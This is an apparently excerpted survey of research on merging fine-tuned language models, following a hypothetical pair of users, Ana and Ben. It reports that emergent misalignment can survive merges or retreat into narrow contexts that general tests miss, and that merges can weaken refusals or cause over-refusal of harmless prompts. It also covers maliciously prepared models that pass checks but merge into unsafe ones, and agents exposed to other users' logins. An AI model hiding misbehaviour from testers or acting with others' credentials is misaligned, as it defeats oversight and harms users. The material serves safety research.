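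Eight general questions tested for the broad behaviour, such as how to make a quick buck or what the model would do if it ruled the world. The same eight questions, adapted to the adapter's own field, tested for the narrow behaviour. For example, the person who wants a quick buck became a doctor or a financial adviser. A language model scored the answers. An answer counted as misaligned if it made sense but scored below a cutoff for alignment. The misalignment rate is the share of misaligned answers among those that made sense.

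Retention compares this rate before and after a merge:

retention = (merged model's rate − base model's rate) / (original model's rate − base model's rate)

The base models scored zero on both sets of questions, so retention here is the merged model's rate of misaligned answers divided by the original adapter's rate. If an adapter gives misaligned answers 30% of the time and the merged model gives them 12% of the time, retention is 40%.

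The basic merge is linear, with mixing weight λ on the partner's change and 1 − λ on the original adapter's. Zhou and Rodolà also rescaled the partner's change in each part of the network to the same length as the original adapter's, a step they call norm-matching. Without it, a 30% share of a heavily trained partner could be much stronger than a 30% share of a lightly trained one.

### When both adapters share the trait

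The medical and financial adapters were trained on different data but became broadly misaligned in the same way. Zhou and Rodolà merged the two. For comparison, they also merged a misaligned adapter with a benign one trained on an unrelated task. The table shows how much of the broad misalignment remained.

| Partner's share | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, misaligned partner | 89% | 91% | 83% | 96% | 95% | 96% |
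| Qwen, benign partner | 78% | 62% | 37% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama, misaligned partner | 92% | 86% | 88% | 83% | 92% | 91% |
| Llama, benign partner | 77% | 45% | 19% | 5% | 1% | 0% |

When both adapters are misaligned, retention is measured against the weighted average of their own rates. For example, if their rates were 30% and 40%, an equal mix with a rate of 35% would have a retention of 100%. The actual merges retained 83–96%, regardless of each adapter's share. An equal mix with a benign partner left 1% or less.

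As with the personality vectors, averaging two changes keeps whatever they have in common at full size. If both misaligned adapters contain the same part s, which produces the broad misalignment, all of s remains for every λ. This fits the nearly flat rows in the table. With a benign partner, only (1 − λ)s remains. An equal mix then leaves half of s but almost none of the misaligned behaviour, so the behaviour must depend very steeply on the size of the change. On Qwen, raising the benign partner's share from 30% to 40% cut retention from 37% to 10%.

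This explanation assumes that training on medicine and training on finance change the model in overlapping ways. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) found some evidence for this in a smaller Qwen model with three billion parameters. Haseeb and Tahir trained three adapters, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions for extreme sports, and then ranked 368 attention heads (components that carry information from one position in the text to another) by how far each moved the model towards misalignment.

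Three heads were in the top five for all three adapters. When Haseeb and Tahir replaced the output of each adapter's top five heads with the base model's output, the misalignment rate fell from 38.9% to 22.9% for medicine, from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance and from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports. These rates come from only nine questions. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. Transplanting their output from one adapted model to another restored 59% to 119% of their original effect on which answers the model favoured.

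*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) provides similar evidence. Removing a small set of weights identified in one field reduced the emergent misalignment that came from training on another. Neither study merged models, but both make it plausible that two misaligned adapters reinforce each other when averaged.

A merged model with 95% retention may still misbehave in different ways from its parents. Domingues and colleagues tested eight models, each fine-tuned on thirteen datasets, for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with almost the same overall rate of bad behaviour often had quite different rates of each kind. A merge could therefore keep the overall rate but replace some deception with dangerous advice.

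### The broad behaviour fades first

As a benign partner's share of the merge grows, the broad misalignment disappears faster than the narrow harm. With a 10% partner share, the medical adapter on Qwen retained 8 percentage points less of its broad misalignment than of its narrow harm. With a 40% share, it retained 10% of the broad misalignment and 37% of the narrow harm.

Averaging shrinks the adapter's whole change by the same factor, so the arithmetic doesn't explain this difference. Zhou and Rodolà compared the two behaviours for all four adapters at seven mixing weights. The narrow harm survived significantly better in 22 of the 28 comparisons and significantly worse in none. The six unclear cases were mostly merges in which the partner's share was too small to have much effect or so large that both behaviours had nearly disappeared.

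The choice of the second model didn't explain the result. Zhou and Rodolà repeated the test on Llama with an adapter for mathematics and one for retrieval (finding relevant text). This brought the total to 44 significant differences in 56 comparisons, again with no reversals. Changing the cutoffs for what counts as misaligned or coherent didn't reverse any of the original 28 comparisons either.

Even merging with an adapter made of random numbers had a similar effect, though the size of the effect varied a lot. When the random adapter made up 25% of the merge, the medical adapter on Qwen kept 38% of its broad misalignment and 67% of its narrow harm, while the financial adapter on the same model kept 87% and 88%. The same trait can therefore survive merging much better in one adapter than in another.

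Zhou and Rodolà argue that the narrow harm outlasts the broad misalignment because the weights encode the narrow behaviour several times over. To test this without merging in another model, they deleted random entries from each adapter's weight change. The narrow harm survived better than the broad misalignment in all 30 comparisons. When they kept 60% of the entries, about 30% of the narrow harm remained on Qwen and 20% on Llama, but no more than about 10% of the broad misalignment remained on either.

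This test may partly measure the strength of the change instead of its redundancy. Deleting half the entries at random halves the change on average, unless the remaining entries are scaled up, as in DARE. Zhou and Rodolà apparently did not scale them up. On Qwen, the deletion left 1% of the broad misalignment, the same as an equal mix with the benign adapter. Yu and colleagues also found that dropping 30% or 40% of a model's changes without rescaling clearly harmed its performance. So the narrow harm may survive because a weaker change is enough to produce it, whether or not the weights store it redundantly.

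The broad misalignment doesn't depend on many tiny changes. On Qwen, keeping only the largest quarter of the entries preserved 74% of that misalignment and 86% of the narrow harm, while keeping a random quarter preserved neither.

### The merging rule and the partner's size

Zhou and Rodolà also compared five rules for merging a misaligned model with a benign one. The table gives the results for Qwen, with broad misalignment first and narrow harm second.

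| Merging rule | Partner's share 10% | Partner's share 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 85% / 85% | 34% / 50% |
| DARE | 86% / 85% | 30% / 55% |
| Magnitude pruning | 76% / 82% | 20% / 44% |
| DARE with TIES | 55% / 73% | 13% / 36% |
| TIES | 48% / 66% | 8% / 30% |

The small differences mean little, because what appears to be the same linear merge gave different results in two experiments. On Qwen, with a 25% share for the partner, it kept 51% of the broad misalignment in the main experiment and 36% in this one, which used about a third as many answers. But TIES kept less of the misalignment than the linear merge did at every share from 10% to 40%, on both models.

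TIES did poorly even though Yadav and colleagues designed it to protect each model's skills from interference. Most of the damage seems to come from its sign election, not its trimming. Magnitude pruning, which also trims small changes but has no sign election, did much better than TIES. DARE alone did about as well as the linear merge, but it did much worse when followed by TIES's sign election. All five rules removed nearly everything when the models were mixed equally.

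Few people who merge adapters in practice would match their norms, so Zhou and Rodolà repeated some merges with the partner adapters at their natural size. With the mathematics adapter, the broad misalignment still faded before the narrow harm at all five mixing weights. With the retrieval adapter, a share of only 10% removed both.

An adapter's mixing weight can thus be a very poor guide to its influence. If one adapter's change had length 20 and the other's had length 1, the first would add a change of length 2 at a 10% share, while the second would add only 0.9 at a 90% share. This is one possible explanation for the retrieval result, which Zhou and Rodolà attribute to that adapter's strong aligning effect. Ana and Ben could agree on equal shares and still get an assistant that behaves almost entirely like the more heavily trained of the two.

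### Why a merged model can look safer than it is

Suppose a company downloads an adapter, suspects it is misaligned, and merges it with a benign one. Before the merge, the adapted model gave harmful answers to 30% of general questions and 30% of medical ones. With the retention figures for the medical adapter on Qwen at a 40% benign share, these rates would fall to 3% and about 11%. A tester who asks 20 general questions would then have a 54% chance of seeing no harmful answers, even though the model still answers about one in nine medical questions harmfully.

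People often notice a bad adapter because it misbehaves broadly. Merging removes much of this misbehaviour but leaves some of the narrow harm. A tester could find that harm by asking medical questions, but only if they knew or guessed what the adapter was trained on.

Dubiński and colleagues found a similar problem when they mixed training data instead of weights. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, under 0.4% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned. But a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when told to format its answers as Python strings, a format that resembles the code in the training data.

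In another of their tests, 20% of the training data consisted of fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

The questions that Zhou and Rodolà used to test for the narrow harm closely resemble the one about the fishing trip. One comes from a person who is bored while waiting in a bank and isn't asking for financial advice. Some of what Zhou and Rodolà count as trained behaviour may therefore be broad misalignment that a medical or financial setting triggers. If so, the merge has confined the broad behaviour to situations that resemble the training data, where a general test is unlikely to find it, rather than removing it first.

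### Abilities that appear only in joint training

A merged model can also lack something that training on both sets of data would have produced. Zhou and Rodolà studied this with activation oracles. A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. An activation oracle is an adapted model that takes these numbers as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language.

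Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such oracles on fairly simple tasks, such as judging from the activations whether a film review was positive or what tone a model's instructions called for. They tested the oracles on models fine-tuned to play Taboo, which give hints about a secret word but never say it. Although the oracles had not been trained to find secret words, the best one identified 21% of them, compared with 4% for the best earlier technique based on the model's internals.

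Zhou and Rodolà merged two oracles in many ways. One had been trained on yes-or-no classification and the other on questions about a model's instructions. Before merging, neither found the secret word more than 9.5% of the time. The merged oracles found it between 6.2% and 12.6% of the time, while a third oracle, trained on both tasks together, found it 23.7% of the time. The best merge had 53% of the joint oracle's ability to find secret words, but 84% of its ability to classify, a task the joint oracle was trained on.

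They explain this geometrically. A weighted merge can only produce combinations of its parents' changes. Suppose the parents' changes are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and joint training produces (1, 1, 1.84). The closest merge is (1, 1, 0), because both parents have 0 in the third position. Its squared length is 2, which is 37% of the joint change's squared length of about 5.4. Zhou and Rodolà could rebuild the same share for the oracle based on Qwen3-8B, and they reached 40% with separate mixing weights for each part of the network.

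The base model found no secret words when given only the part of the joint oracle that couldn't be rebuilt. Gradually adding that part to the closest merge raised accuracy almost linearly from 9.7% to 23.7%, so the joint oracle does need it. But being able to rebuild only a small share of the joint oracle wouldn't prove that merging must fail, since two training runs can reach similar abilities through different changes. The better evidence is that none of the merges tested came close to matching the joint oracle.

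Merging sometimes produces abilities that neither parent has. *LoRA Soups* (Prabhakar, Li and colleagues, 2024) merged an adapter for mathematics with one for code and tested the result on word problems with awkward numbers, which a model can solve by writing a short program. The merged adapter solved 21.1% of the problems, compared with 14.2% for the mathematics adapter, 8.0% for the code adapter, and 18.8% for an adapter trained on both datasets together.

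In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2024), a merge of one Japanese model and two English mathematics models scored 52.0% on mathematics problems in Japanese, although none of the three scored above 30.0%.

In both cases, each parent already had a skill that the task clearly needed, whereas it is hard to say which two skills are needed to find a secret word. The merging was also more careful. Prabhakar and colleagues trained the mixing weights for each layer on a small sample of both datasets, and Akiba and colleagues tried 1,000 settings on similar problems. When Akiba and colleagues merged the same three models by TIES without this search, the result scored 4.4%. Zhou and Rodolà chose their separate mixing weights to imitate the joint oracle's change, not to find more secret words, so their results don't show whether a direct search would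 have done better.

A shared assistant would need some abilities that neither Ana's nor Ben's assistant had reason to learn, such as noticing that a trip Ana wants would clash with a meeting Ben has arranged. If this mostly requires combining skills that both assistants already have, merging them might be enough. If it requires practice with two users at once, Ana and Ben will probably have to train the shared assistant to do it.

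### Values held by both users' assistants or by only one

These experiments differ from Ana's and Ben's case because Zhou and Rodolà merged only adapters, not whole models, and none of the behaviours they measured was a value learned from a particular user. Language models did nearly all the scoring. A second model agreed with the first well beyond chance (a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement), and so did one person, who judged only 62 answers. The main experiments used roughly 1,400 answers for each setting but only eight questions for each behaviour. Domingues and colleagues warn that misalignment rates depend heavily on which few questions researchers ask.

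Emergent misalignment may be an unusually unstable trait. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost immediately, but that much of this effect came from differences in answer length. A user's preferences might be either more stable or less stable than emergent misalignment.

An older experiment comes closer to personal content. *Fuse to Forget* (Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava, 2023) trained three copies of GPT-2 until each had largely memorised 3,000 news articles, 1,000 of which were common to all three, and then averaged the copies. It measured memorisation by comparing the probabilities that the base model and the trained model assign to an article. The measure is 1.00 for the base model, and lower values mean more memorisation.

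Each copy scored 0.22 on its own articles, where a lower score means more memorisation. The average of the three copies scored 0.24 on the articles that all three had seen and about 0.66 on those that only one had seen. On a rough scale from the base model (0%) to full memorisation (100%), these scores are 97% and 44%. A single model trained on all the articles scored 0.32, or about 87%, whether or not the articles were shared.

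Memorised text thus follows the same pattern as misalignment, though the unshared articles faded much less. One can reasonably infer that a value both Ana's and Ben's assistants have learned would mostly survive averaging, whatever the mixing weight. For example, if both have learned never to pay a supplier late, the merged assistant should rarely do so. This requires that the two assistants learned the value through similar changes to their weights, which they may not have done even if Ana and Ben agree on it.

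Merging would weaken a value that only one assistant has learned, perhaps by far more than that assistant's share of the merge suggests. Suppose that Ana trained her assistant to book cheap travel and it became thrifty about everything. If the general trait again fades before the trained behavior, an equal merge of her assistant with another might still book fairly cheap flights but no longer question the price of office furniture. Ana would probably test it on flights, since she trained hers to book them, and conclude that her assistant's thrift had survived.

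Merging is particularly likely to weaken commitments, because most of them belong to only one assistant. For example, Ana asked her assistant not to mention selling her share. Nothing in the weights of Ben's assistant could reinforce that commitment, so merging could weaken it even though the training of Ben's assistant never opposed it.

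## Whether refusals and other trained behaviour survive a merge

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, avoid toxic language and answer honestly. These behaviours aren't specific to Ana or Ben, but they are more like commitments than a preference about email length is, because developers instilled them deliberately and rely on them. Researchers have tested these behaviours in many merges, and their results seem to conflict.

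Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues showed in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (2024) that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can make the result unsafe, and they proposed using synthetic safety data to correct this. In later studies, some merges lost nearly all of a safety behaviour, some kept most of it, and some were safer than any of their parent models. Emergent misalignment mostly faded when the misaligned model was merged with a benign one.

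The disagreement comes partly from where the behaviour is stored. In the formula θ₀ + a·τ(Ana) + b·τ(Ben), everything the base model already does is in θ₀, which merging doesn't scale down. If both assistants started from a chat model already trained to refuse dangerous requests, the refusals are in θ₀, and merging weakens them only if a task vector counteracts them. If the refusals came with one of the task vectors, merging scales them down along with everything else in that vector.

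### Merging a chat model back towards its base

The simplest example of the second kind is a chat model merged with the pre-trained model it came from, because one task vector contains everything the developer taught it. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) made such merges because chat training makes models overconfident, and blending in some of the pre-trained model restores part of their calibration. The researchers mostly used SLERP, which moves from one set of weights to the other along an arc instead of a straight line.

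They tested how this affected safety by running two benchmarks on merges of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B. ToxiGen covers implicit hate speech (higher scores are safer), and WMDP measures hazardous knowledge (lower scores are safer).

| Chat model's share | 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, ToxiGen | 43.2 | 43.2 | 43.2 | 43.3 | 54.6 | 58.2 | 86.4 |
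| Qwen, ToxiGen | 60.3 | 59.3 | 58.0 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 82.8 |
| Gemma, WMDP | 56.2 | 57.2 | 57.8 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 56.4 |
| Qwen, WMDP | 60.8 | 60.8 | 60.8 | 62.1 | 62.5 | 62.1 | 58.4 |

Merging hardly changes hazardous knowledge, presumably because most of it comes from pre-training and both parent models have it. The toxicity score falls sharply. When the chat model made up 90% of the merge, Gemma retained 35% of what chat training had added to its score, and Qwen retained none of it.

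The sudden drop may partly reflect how the benchmark works. Gemma scored exactly 43.2 at four different shares, as one would expect if it gave the same answer to nearly every question. Neither benchmark measures refusals directly.

Hu and colleagues argue that the base model is a "safety floor". Anyone can already download it, so merging it with the chat model creates no new risk, and the merge must be at least as safe as the base. The point about availability is reasonable, since anyone could make the merge from the two public models. But it doesn't follow that the merge is as safe as the base, and their own results give some reason to doubt it. All nine Qwen merges scored below the base on ToxiGen, and all nine Gemma merges showed more hazardous knowledge than either parent.

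These differences are only one to three points and could be noise. The larger problem is that a merged model can behave in ways that don't fall between its parents' behaviour, even though its weights lie between theirs. The paper's main finding depends on this. The Gemma merge with a 40% share for the chat model scored 44.3% on a hard test of general knowledge, against 42.4% for the base model and 39.8% for the chat model. If a merge can be more accurate than both parents, it could also be more harmful than both.

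Safety also depends on how a model's abilities combine. In a standard test, the Gemma base model followed 19% of the instructions, the chat model followed 77%, and the merge with a 90% chat share followed 76%. Because that merge still follows instructions but has lost about two-thirds of the chat model's gain on ToxiGen, it could well be more dangerous than a base model that is neither cautious nor good at following instructions.

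A guarantee that the merged assistant does no worse than the base model would be of little use to Ana and Ben anyway. The base model was not adapted to either of them, so an assistant that falls back to its level has lost everything it learned from them.

### When one parent supplies the refusals

A merge of several specialist models often includes one trained for safety. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) trained five adapters for small Qwen 3.5 models, one each for mathematics, code, instruction following, multilingual tasks, and safety. They merged all five and measured how often the merged model refused harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark.

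Changing only the merging rule doubled the refusal rate of the four-billion-parameter model when each adapter was trained to its lowest validation error. The rate was 25.5% with plain averaging, 42.0% with added scaled task vectors, and 53.5% with TIES, with or without DARE. A plausible reason is that averaging five models shrinks the safety adapter's change to a fifth of its size, which TIES is designed to prevent.

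This seems to contradict Zhou and Rodolà, who found that TIES removed more misalignment than linear merging. But they merged only two adapters, and they gave the misaligned one at least 60% of the weight in the merges where the two methods differed, so linear merging diluted it much less.

Training the adapters for longer widened the differences between the merging rules. At five times the usual length, plain averaging produced a model that refused only 6.0% of the harmful requests. TIES did best at three times the usual length, with 68.5%. This result did not carry over to the slightly smaller two-billion-parameter model, where the same extra training cut the refusal rate under TIES from 36.0% to 16.5%, while the rate under DARE with TIES rose slightly to 40.5%.

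Kozodoi and colleagues also tried a "greedy" rule, which adds a model to the merge only if doing so improves a validation score. The rule preserved refusals no better than plain averaging. They suggest that it may leave out the safety adapter when that adapter lowers accuracy, so a team that selects models by task performance could discard the safety training without noticing.

Two safety behaviours can also interfere with each other when models are merged. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small chat model, to rate how harmful a medical request is on a scale from 0 to 3. They trained another copy to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into giving harmful answers. The table shows the results of merging the two copies in equal shares.

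| Model | Harm rated correctly | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Trained to rate | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Linear merge | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

Relative to the original model, the linear merge retained 88% of the gain in refusals but only 16% of the gain in ratings. SLERP gave nearly the same result. The two task vectors were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of 0.011. But the refusal vector was four to five times as long in every layer and determined the sign in 73.5% of the sign conflicts, which explains why TIES favoured it so strongly.

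The refusing model had trained on about 262,000 examples and the rating model on about 9,000, so Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusing model on 9,000 examples and merged again. Under DARE with TIES, the outcome reversed. The merged model rated 20.0% of requests correctly, its refusal rate fell to 29.2%, and almost none of the refusal training remained. But the linear merge still rated only 10.5% correctly, and the TIES merge only 0.4%. The imbalance in training data is therefore at most part of the explanation. Scaling both vectors to the same length before merging, as Zhou and Rodolà did, would test the role of vector size more directly.

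The paper's subtitle, "When Refusal Overwrites Recognition", may overstate the result. Random guessing among four ratings would be right about a quarter of the time, so models that score below 1% are probably not giving ratings at all. They may still recognise that a request is harmful and refuse it, as half of their training taught them to do.

Regardless of how merging affected recognition, the merged models clearly refused too often. They refused 19% to 27% of harmless prompts, compared with 7% for the original model. A tester who checked only jailbreaks would consider all these merges successful.

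### Honesty and needless refusals

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, measured several of these behaviours at once. They trained five versions each of two chat models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, on pairs of better and worse answers. Three versions aimed at helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness alone, and two aimed at helpfulness together with one of the others. They used twelve existing merging rules and one of their own to combine each model's five versions, and compared the merged models with single models trained on all the data.

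On Llama, eleven of the twelve existing merging rules produced a model that was more honest than the original, judging by a test for made-up answers. The original scored 53.5 and the best merge scored 59.3, higher than any of the five parents. On Mistral, every merge was less honest than the original, which scored 62.2. The merges scored between 56.1 and 61.8, even though the parent trained for honesty scored 65.2.

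The Mistral merges probably did worse because one parent had already lost some honesty before the merge. The version trained for helpfulness and harmlessness had fallen to 50.6 on honesty, which brought the average score of the five parents down to 59.3. A plain average of their weights scored 60.6, slightly above the parents' average.

In this case, training one model on all the data preserved honesty better than merging did. The three Mistral models trained this way each scored about 62 for honesty, higher than any merged model. On the overall measure, which averages the relative gains in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the best jointly trained model beat nine of the twelve existing merging rules on both Llama and Mistral. Yang and colleagues' own rule, which gives more weight to a model's unusually large changes, beat joint training, with average gains of 15.0% versus 10.2% on Llama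 and 3.4% versus 1.5% on Mistral.

The harmlessness score hides a trade-off because it averages two tests. One measures whether the model responds safely to harmful requests, and the other measures whether it avoids refusing requests that only sound harmful. The original Llama was very cautious, scoring 91.2 on the first test and 27.0 on the second. One merge, which combined TIES with DELLA, a form of random deletion, scored 88.0 and 70.0. Its average was a third higher than the original's, so it counts as far more harmless, although it handled harmful requests slightly worse.

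Many users would welcome that change, since the original refused so much. But it shows why the two tests need separate scores. If Ana and Ben merged their assistants and saw only the average of the two scores, they couldn't tell whether the merged assistant was safer or just more willing to answer.

### Suppressed behaviour that returns

Fine-tuning often suppresses a behaviour without erasing the base model's ability to produce it. The suppression comes from the task vector, so a merge that shrinks this vector may bring the behaviour back, even if the other parent model never learned it.

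In *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces*, Zou (2026) tested whether merged models would show their reasoning after being told not to. The base model was Qwen3-14B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers. Zou merged an adapter trained on medical text with one trained on following instructions, in six different proportions, and searched the merged models' answers for signs of reasoning, such as reasoning tags or the words "step by step".

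As the medical adapter's share grew, more reasoning appeared in the answers despite the ban, and the models followed instructions less well. The decline wasn't steady, so a merge halfway between two tested proportions could be worse than both. Zou attributes the effect to a conflict in the network's last six to ten layers, where the instruction adapter suppresses the reasoning and the medical adapter restores it.

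The evidence is weaker than the paper's headline figure suggests. Zou reports that merging increased the leakage 3 to 15 times, but this compares the medical adapter alone with the instruction adapter alone, neither of which is a mixture. Zou also acknowledges that the medical training data may have contained written-out reasoning. If so, the medical adapter taught the model the behaviour rather than uncovering behaviour that was already there.

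The wording of the ban also matters. With no adapter, the smaller Qwen3-8B showed reasoning in 1% to 2% of answers when the prompt politely asked it not to. It did so in 64% to 72% of answers when the prompt used capital letters to forbid reasoning and named the tags. A test that used only one of these prompts would be very misleading about what the model suppresses.

Ben should still take the possibility seriously. Suppose his assistant had learned about his divorce through training, and he later trained it to stop mentioning the subject. The facts could remain in the weights even though the assistant no longer mentioned them. An equal merge would halve both the changes that store the facts and the changes that keep the assistant from mentioning them, but their effects might not weaken at the same rate.

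### Agents trained by reinforcement learning

Most of the models discussed so far learned from example answers, but developers increasingly train agents by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for completing tasks. In *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning produces task vectors with a different structure, which ordinary averaging merges badly.

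They compared three agents trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, counting a parameter as changed if it had moved by more than 0.00001. The coding agent had changed 3.2% of its parameters, the tool-using agent 46.2% and the long-document agent 54.3%. Of the parameters the coding agent had changed, 6.3% were unique to it, meaning that neither of the other agents had changed them. The share was 40.8% for the tool-using agent and 47.5% for the long-document agent.

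Averaging three models shrinks each unique change to a third of its size, which does little to protect the other agents' skills. When Yuan and colleagues added only one agent's unique changes to the base model, performance improved on that agent's tasks and hardly fell on the others. When they shrank those changes to a third, much of the improvement disappeared.

Reinforced Agent Merging (RAM) keeps a parameter change at full size if only one agent made it, and averages a shared change over only the agents that made it. If Ana's and Ben's agents were merged, a change of 0.6 that only Ana's agent made would stay 0.6. If both agents had changed the same parameter, one by 0.8 and the other by 0.4, the merged change would also be 0.6.

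A variant called RAM+ enlarges the unique changes a little to make up for what averaging does to the shared ones. It multiplies them by

1 + 0.1 × (number of shared changes / number of unique changes)

and caps the ratio at 2. The coding agent has about 15 shared changes for each unique one, so the cap applies and its unique changes grow by 20%. The document agent has 1.1 for each unique one, so its unique changes grow by 11%.

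The base model averaged 48.7 across twelve measures of coding, tool use and long documents, while the three specialists averaged 64.4, each on its own tasks. The table shows how much of this gain each merging method retained.

| Merging method | Average score | Share of the specialists' gain |
|---|---|---|
| Adding scaled task vectors | 58.3 | 61% |
| TIES | 60.0 | 72% |
| DARE, then adding | 63.3 | 93% |
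| RAM | 64.8 | 102% |
| RAM+ | 66.6 | 113% |

The single merged agent thus did slightly better than three separate specialists. The advantage over DARE is fairly small, though, and some of RAM+'s lead comes from a well-chosen strength setting. RAM+ averaged between 65.4 and 65.8 with the other three strengths that Yuan and colleagues tried on the same tasks.

These are all skills, and a refusal or a personal habit might merge differently. If they merge the same way, RAM would be good at preserving what only one user's agent has learned, which is where plain averaging does worst. But those changes would then apply to every user. Ben would get Ana's thrift at full strength, since nothing in the merged weights limits it to her requests. Where the two agents had changed the same parameter in opposite directions, RAM would average the changes, as a linear merge does.

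### Merging rules that protect refusals

Several methods try to protect safety during the merge. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, estimate which directions in the weights are responsible for refusal and remove the changes along those directions from the model being merged in. They tested this by merging a model deliberately altered to stop refusing into three chat models and counting the harmful requests that each answered.

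| Chat model | Before merging | Ordinary merge | Merge with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.5% | 46.0% | 18.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.0% | 30.7% | 18.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.3% | 59.0% | 48.0% |

The repair undid the damage and left scores on a mathematics test almost unchanged. It couldn't make a model safer than it had been before the merge, so Mistral still answered nearly half of the harmful requests. It also failed when the other model in the merge weakened refusals in some other way. Merging Qwen with a model trained only on ordinary instructions raised harmful answers from 20% to 28%, and they stayed at 29% after the repair. Merging it with a model that had lost its refusals through a different kind of training raised them to 47%, and the repair reduced this only to 45%.

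*SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) merges whole layers from a safety-aligned model into the fine-tuned model, but only where the fine-tuned model's layers have drifted away from safe behaviour. Ma and colleagues compared this method directly with their own repair and found that it restored refusals about as well.

*LED-Merging* (2025) describes a method for finding the neurons that matter to each model and keeping their updates from interfering. It merged a safety-aligned Llama-3-8B, which complied with 21.5% of harmful requests, with a code model that complied with 61.3%. The merged model complied with 14.8%, less than either original model. With Llama-2-13B and several specialists, the merged model complied with 4%, compared with 35% when task vectors were added together.

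Song and Zheng note that subtracting an unwanted task vector aggressively often damages the model's fluency and skills, while subtracting it cautiously may leave the unwanted behaviour in place.

These methods depend on knowing where the behaviour is. To find refusal, Ma and colleagues compared a model that refuses with a version that doesn't. The same comparison for Ana's assistant would require a copy from just before she asked it to keep quiet about selling her share, and few people would think to save one.

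### Why the merged model needs its own tests

The mixing weights and the parents' scores would not have predicted these results. In the Gemma experiments, a behaviour with 50% of the mixing weight kept 88% of its strength in one study, and a behaviour with 90% of the weight kept 35% in another. The difference may depend on how much of its trained change each behaviour could lose and still appear. The refusing model was trained on 262,000 examples, and half of the resulting change was apparently enough to make it refuse. With 9,000 training examples, the same linear merge kept only 62% of the gain. If this carries over to personal assistants, a habit that Ana reinforced every day might survive averaging, but something she confided once probably would not.

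Model size may also matter. Most of these safety experiments used models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. *Command A* (2025), a report on a 111-billion-parameter model from Cohere, found that the specialists lost only 1.8% of their performance on average after linear merging. The merges were also very stable, with few sudden failures. These results are for skills, so they don't show whether refusals would be equally stable at that scale.

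The merged model's behaviour needs testing directly, because inspecting the weights or testing the parent models can miss failures. Choudhary and colleagues identified the attention heads that the rating model needed. The merged model still needed 49% to 65% of those heads, yet it had almost stopped giving correct ratings. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) shows that models prepared with bad intent can each pass safety checks but produce a merged model that fails them.

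Ana and Ben would therefore have to test the merged assistant itself, both for what it keeps private and for what it will still discuss. When Ben asks about the firm's future, it shouldn't reveal that Ana may sell her share, but it should still help him with next year's budget. When Ana asks, it should discuss the sale freely. An assistant that refused to talk about the firm's future with anyone would keep Ana's secret, but it couldn't help either of them plan.

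## Pooling several users' memories in one store

Ana and Ben could also combine only their assistants' memory stores and leave the weights unchanged. If both assistants run on the same unmodified model, nothing else needs merging. Each record keeps its exact words, whereas averaging weights in experiments often weakened refusals and the recall of memorised articles. The risk is that the assistant retrieves Ana's record while working for Ben. If the record is her seat preference, Ben gets a worse seat. If it is her password, the assistant can act as Ana. If it is something she said in confidence, Ben may learn it, and that can't be undone.

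### Acting with another person's password

In *Whose Credential Is It?*, So, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied passwords, which make it possible to check exactly whose account an agent entered. They used AppWorld, a simulated world of 99 people with accounts on apps such as Gmail, Amazon and Venmo. They put all 763 logins from these people's histories into one store and, for each of 414 tasks, retrieved the five notes that best matched the user's name and the task.

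Those notes included another user's login for 84.7% of the apps that the tasks required. Across 54 versions of the set-up that varied the wording, search method and number of notes, the figure ranged from 28.9% to 99.6%. Only splitting the store by user reduced it to zero.

Yet agents rarely used these logins. DeepSeek Flash used another person's account in none of 60 tasks when the notes described past sessions, and in 3 of 60 when the notes presented the logins as facts about the current user. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in none of 30 tasks with the second kind of note.

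So and colleagues therefore split the chance of harm into three factors:

P(account changed) = P(exposure) × P(action given exposure) × P(change given action)

Exposure means another person's login appears in the prompt. Action means the agent does something in that person's account, and change means the account is different afterwards. The formula is exact if the agent can enter the account only with a login from the prompt and only the owner's session can alter the account. Both conditions hold in AppWorld.

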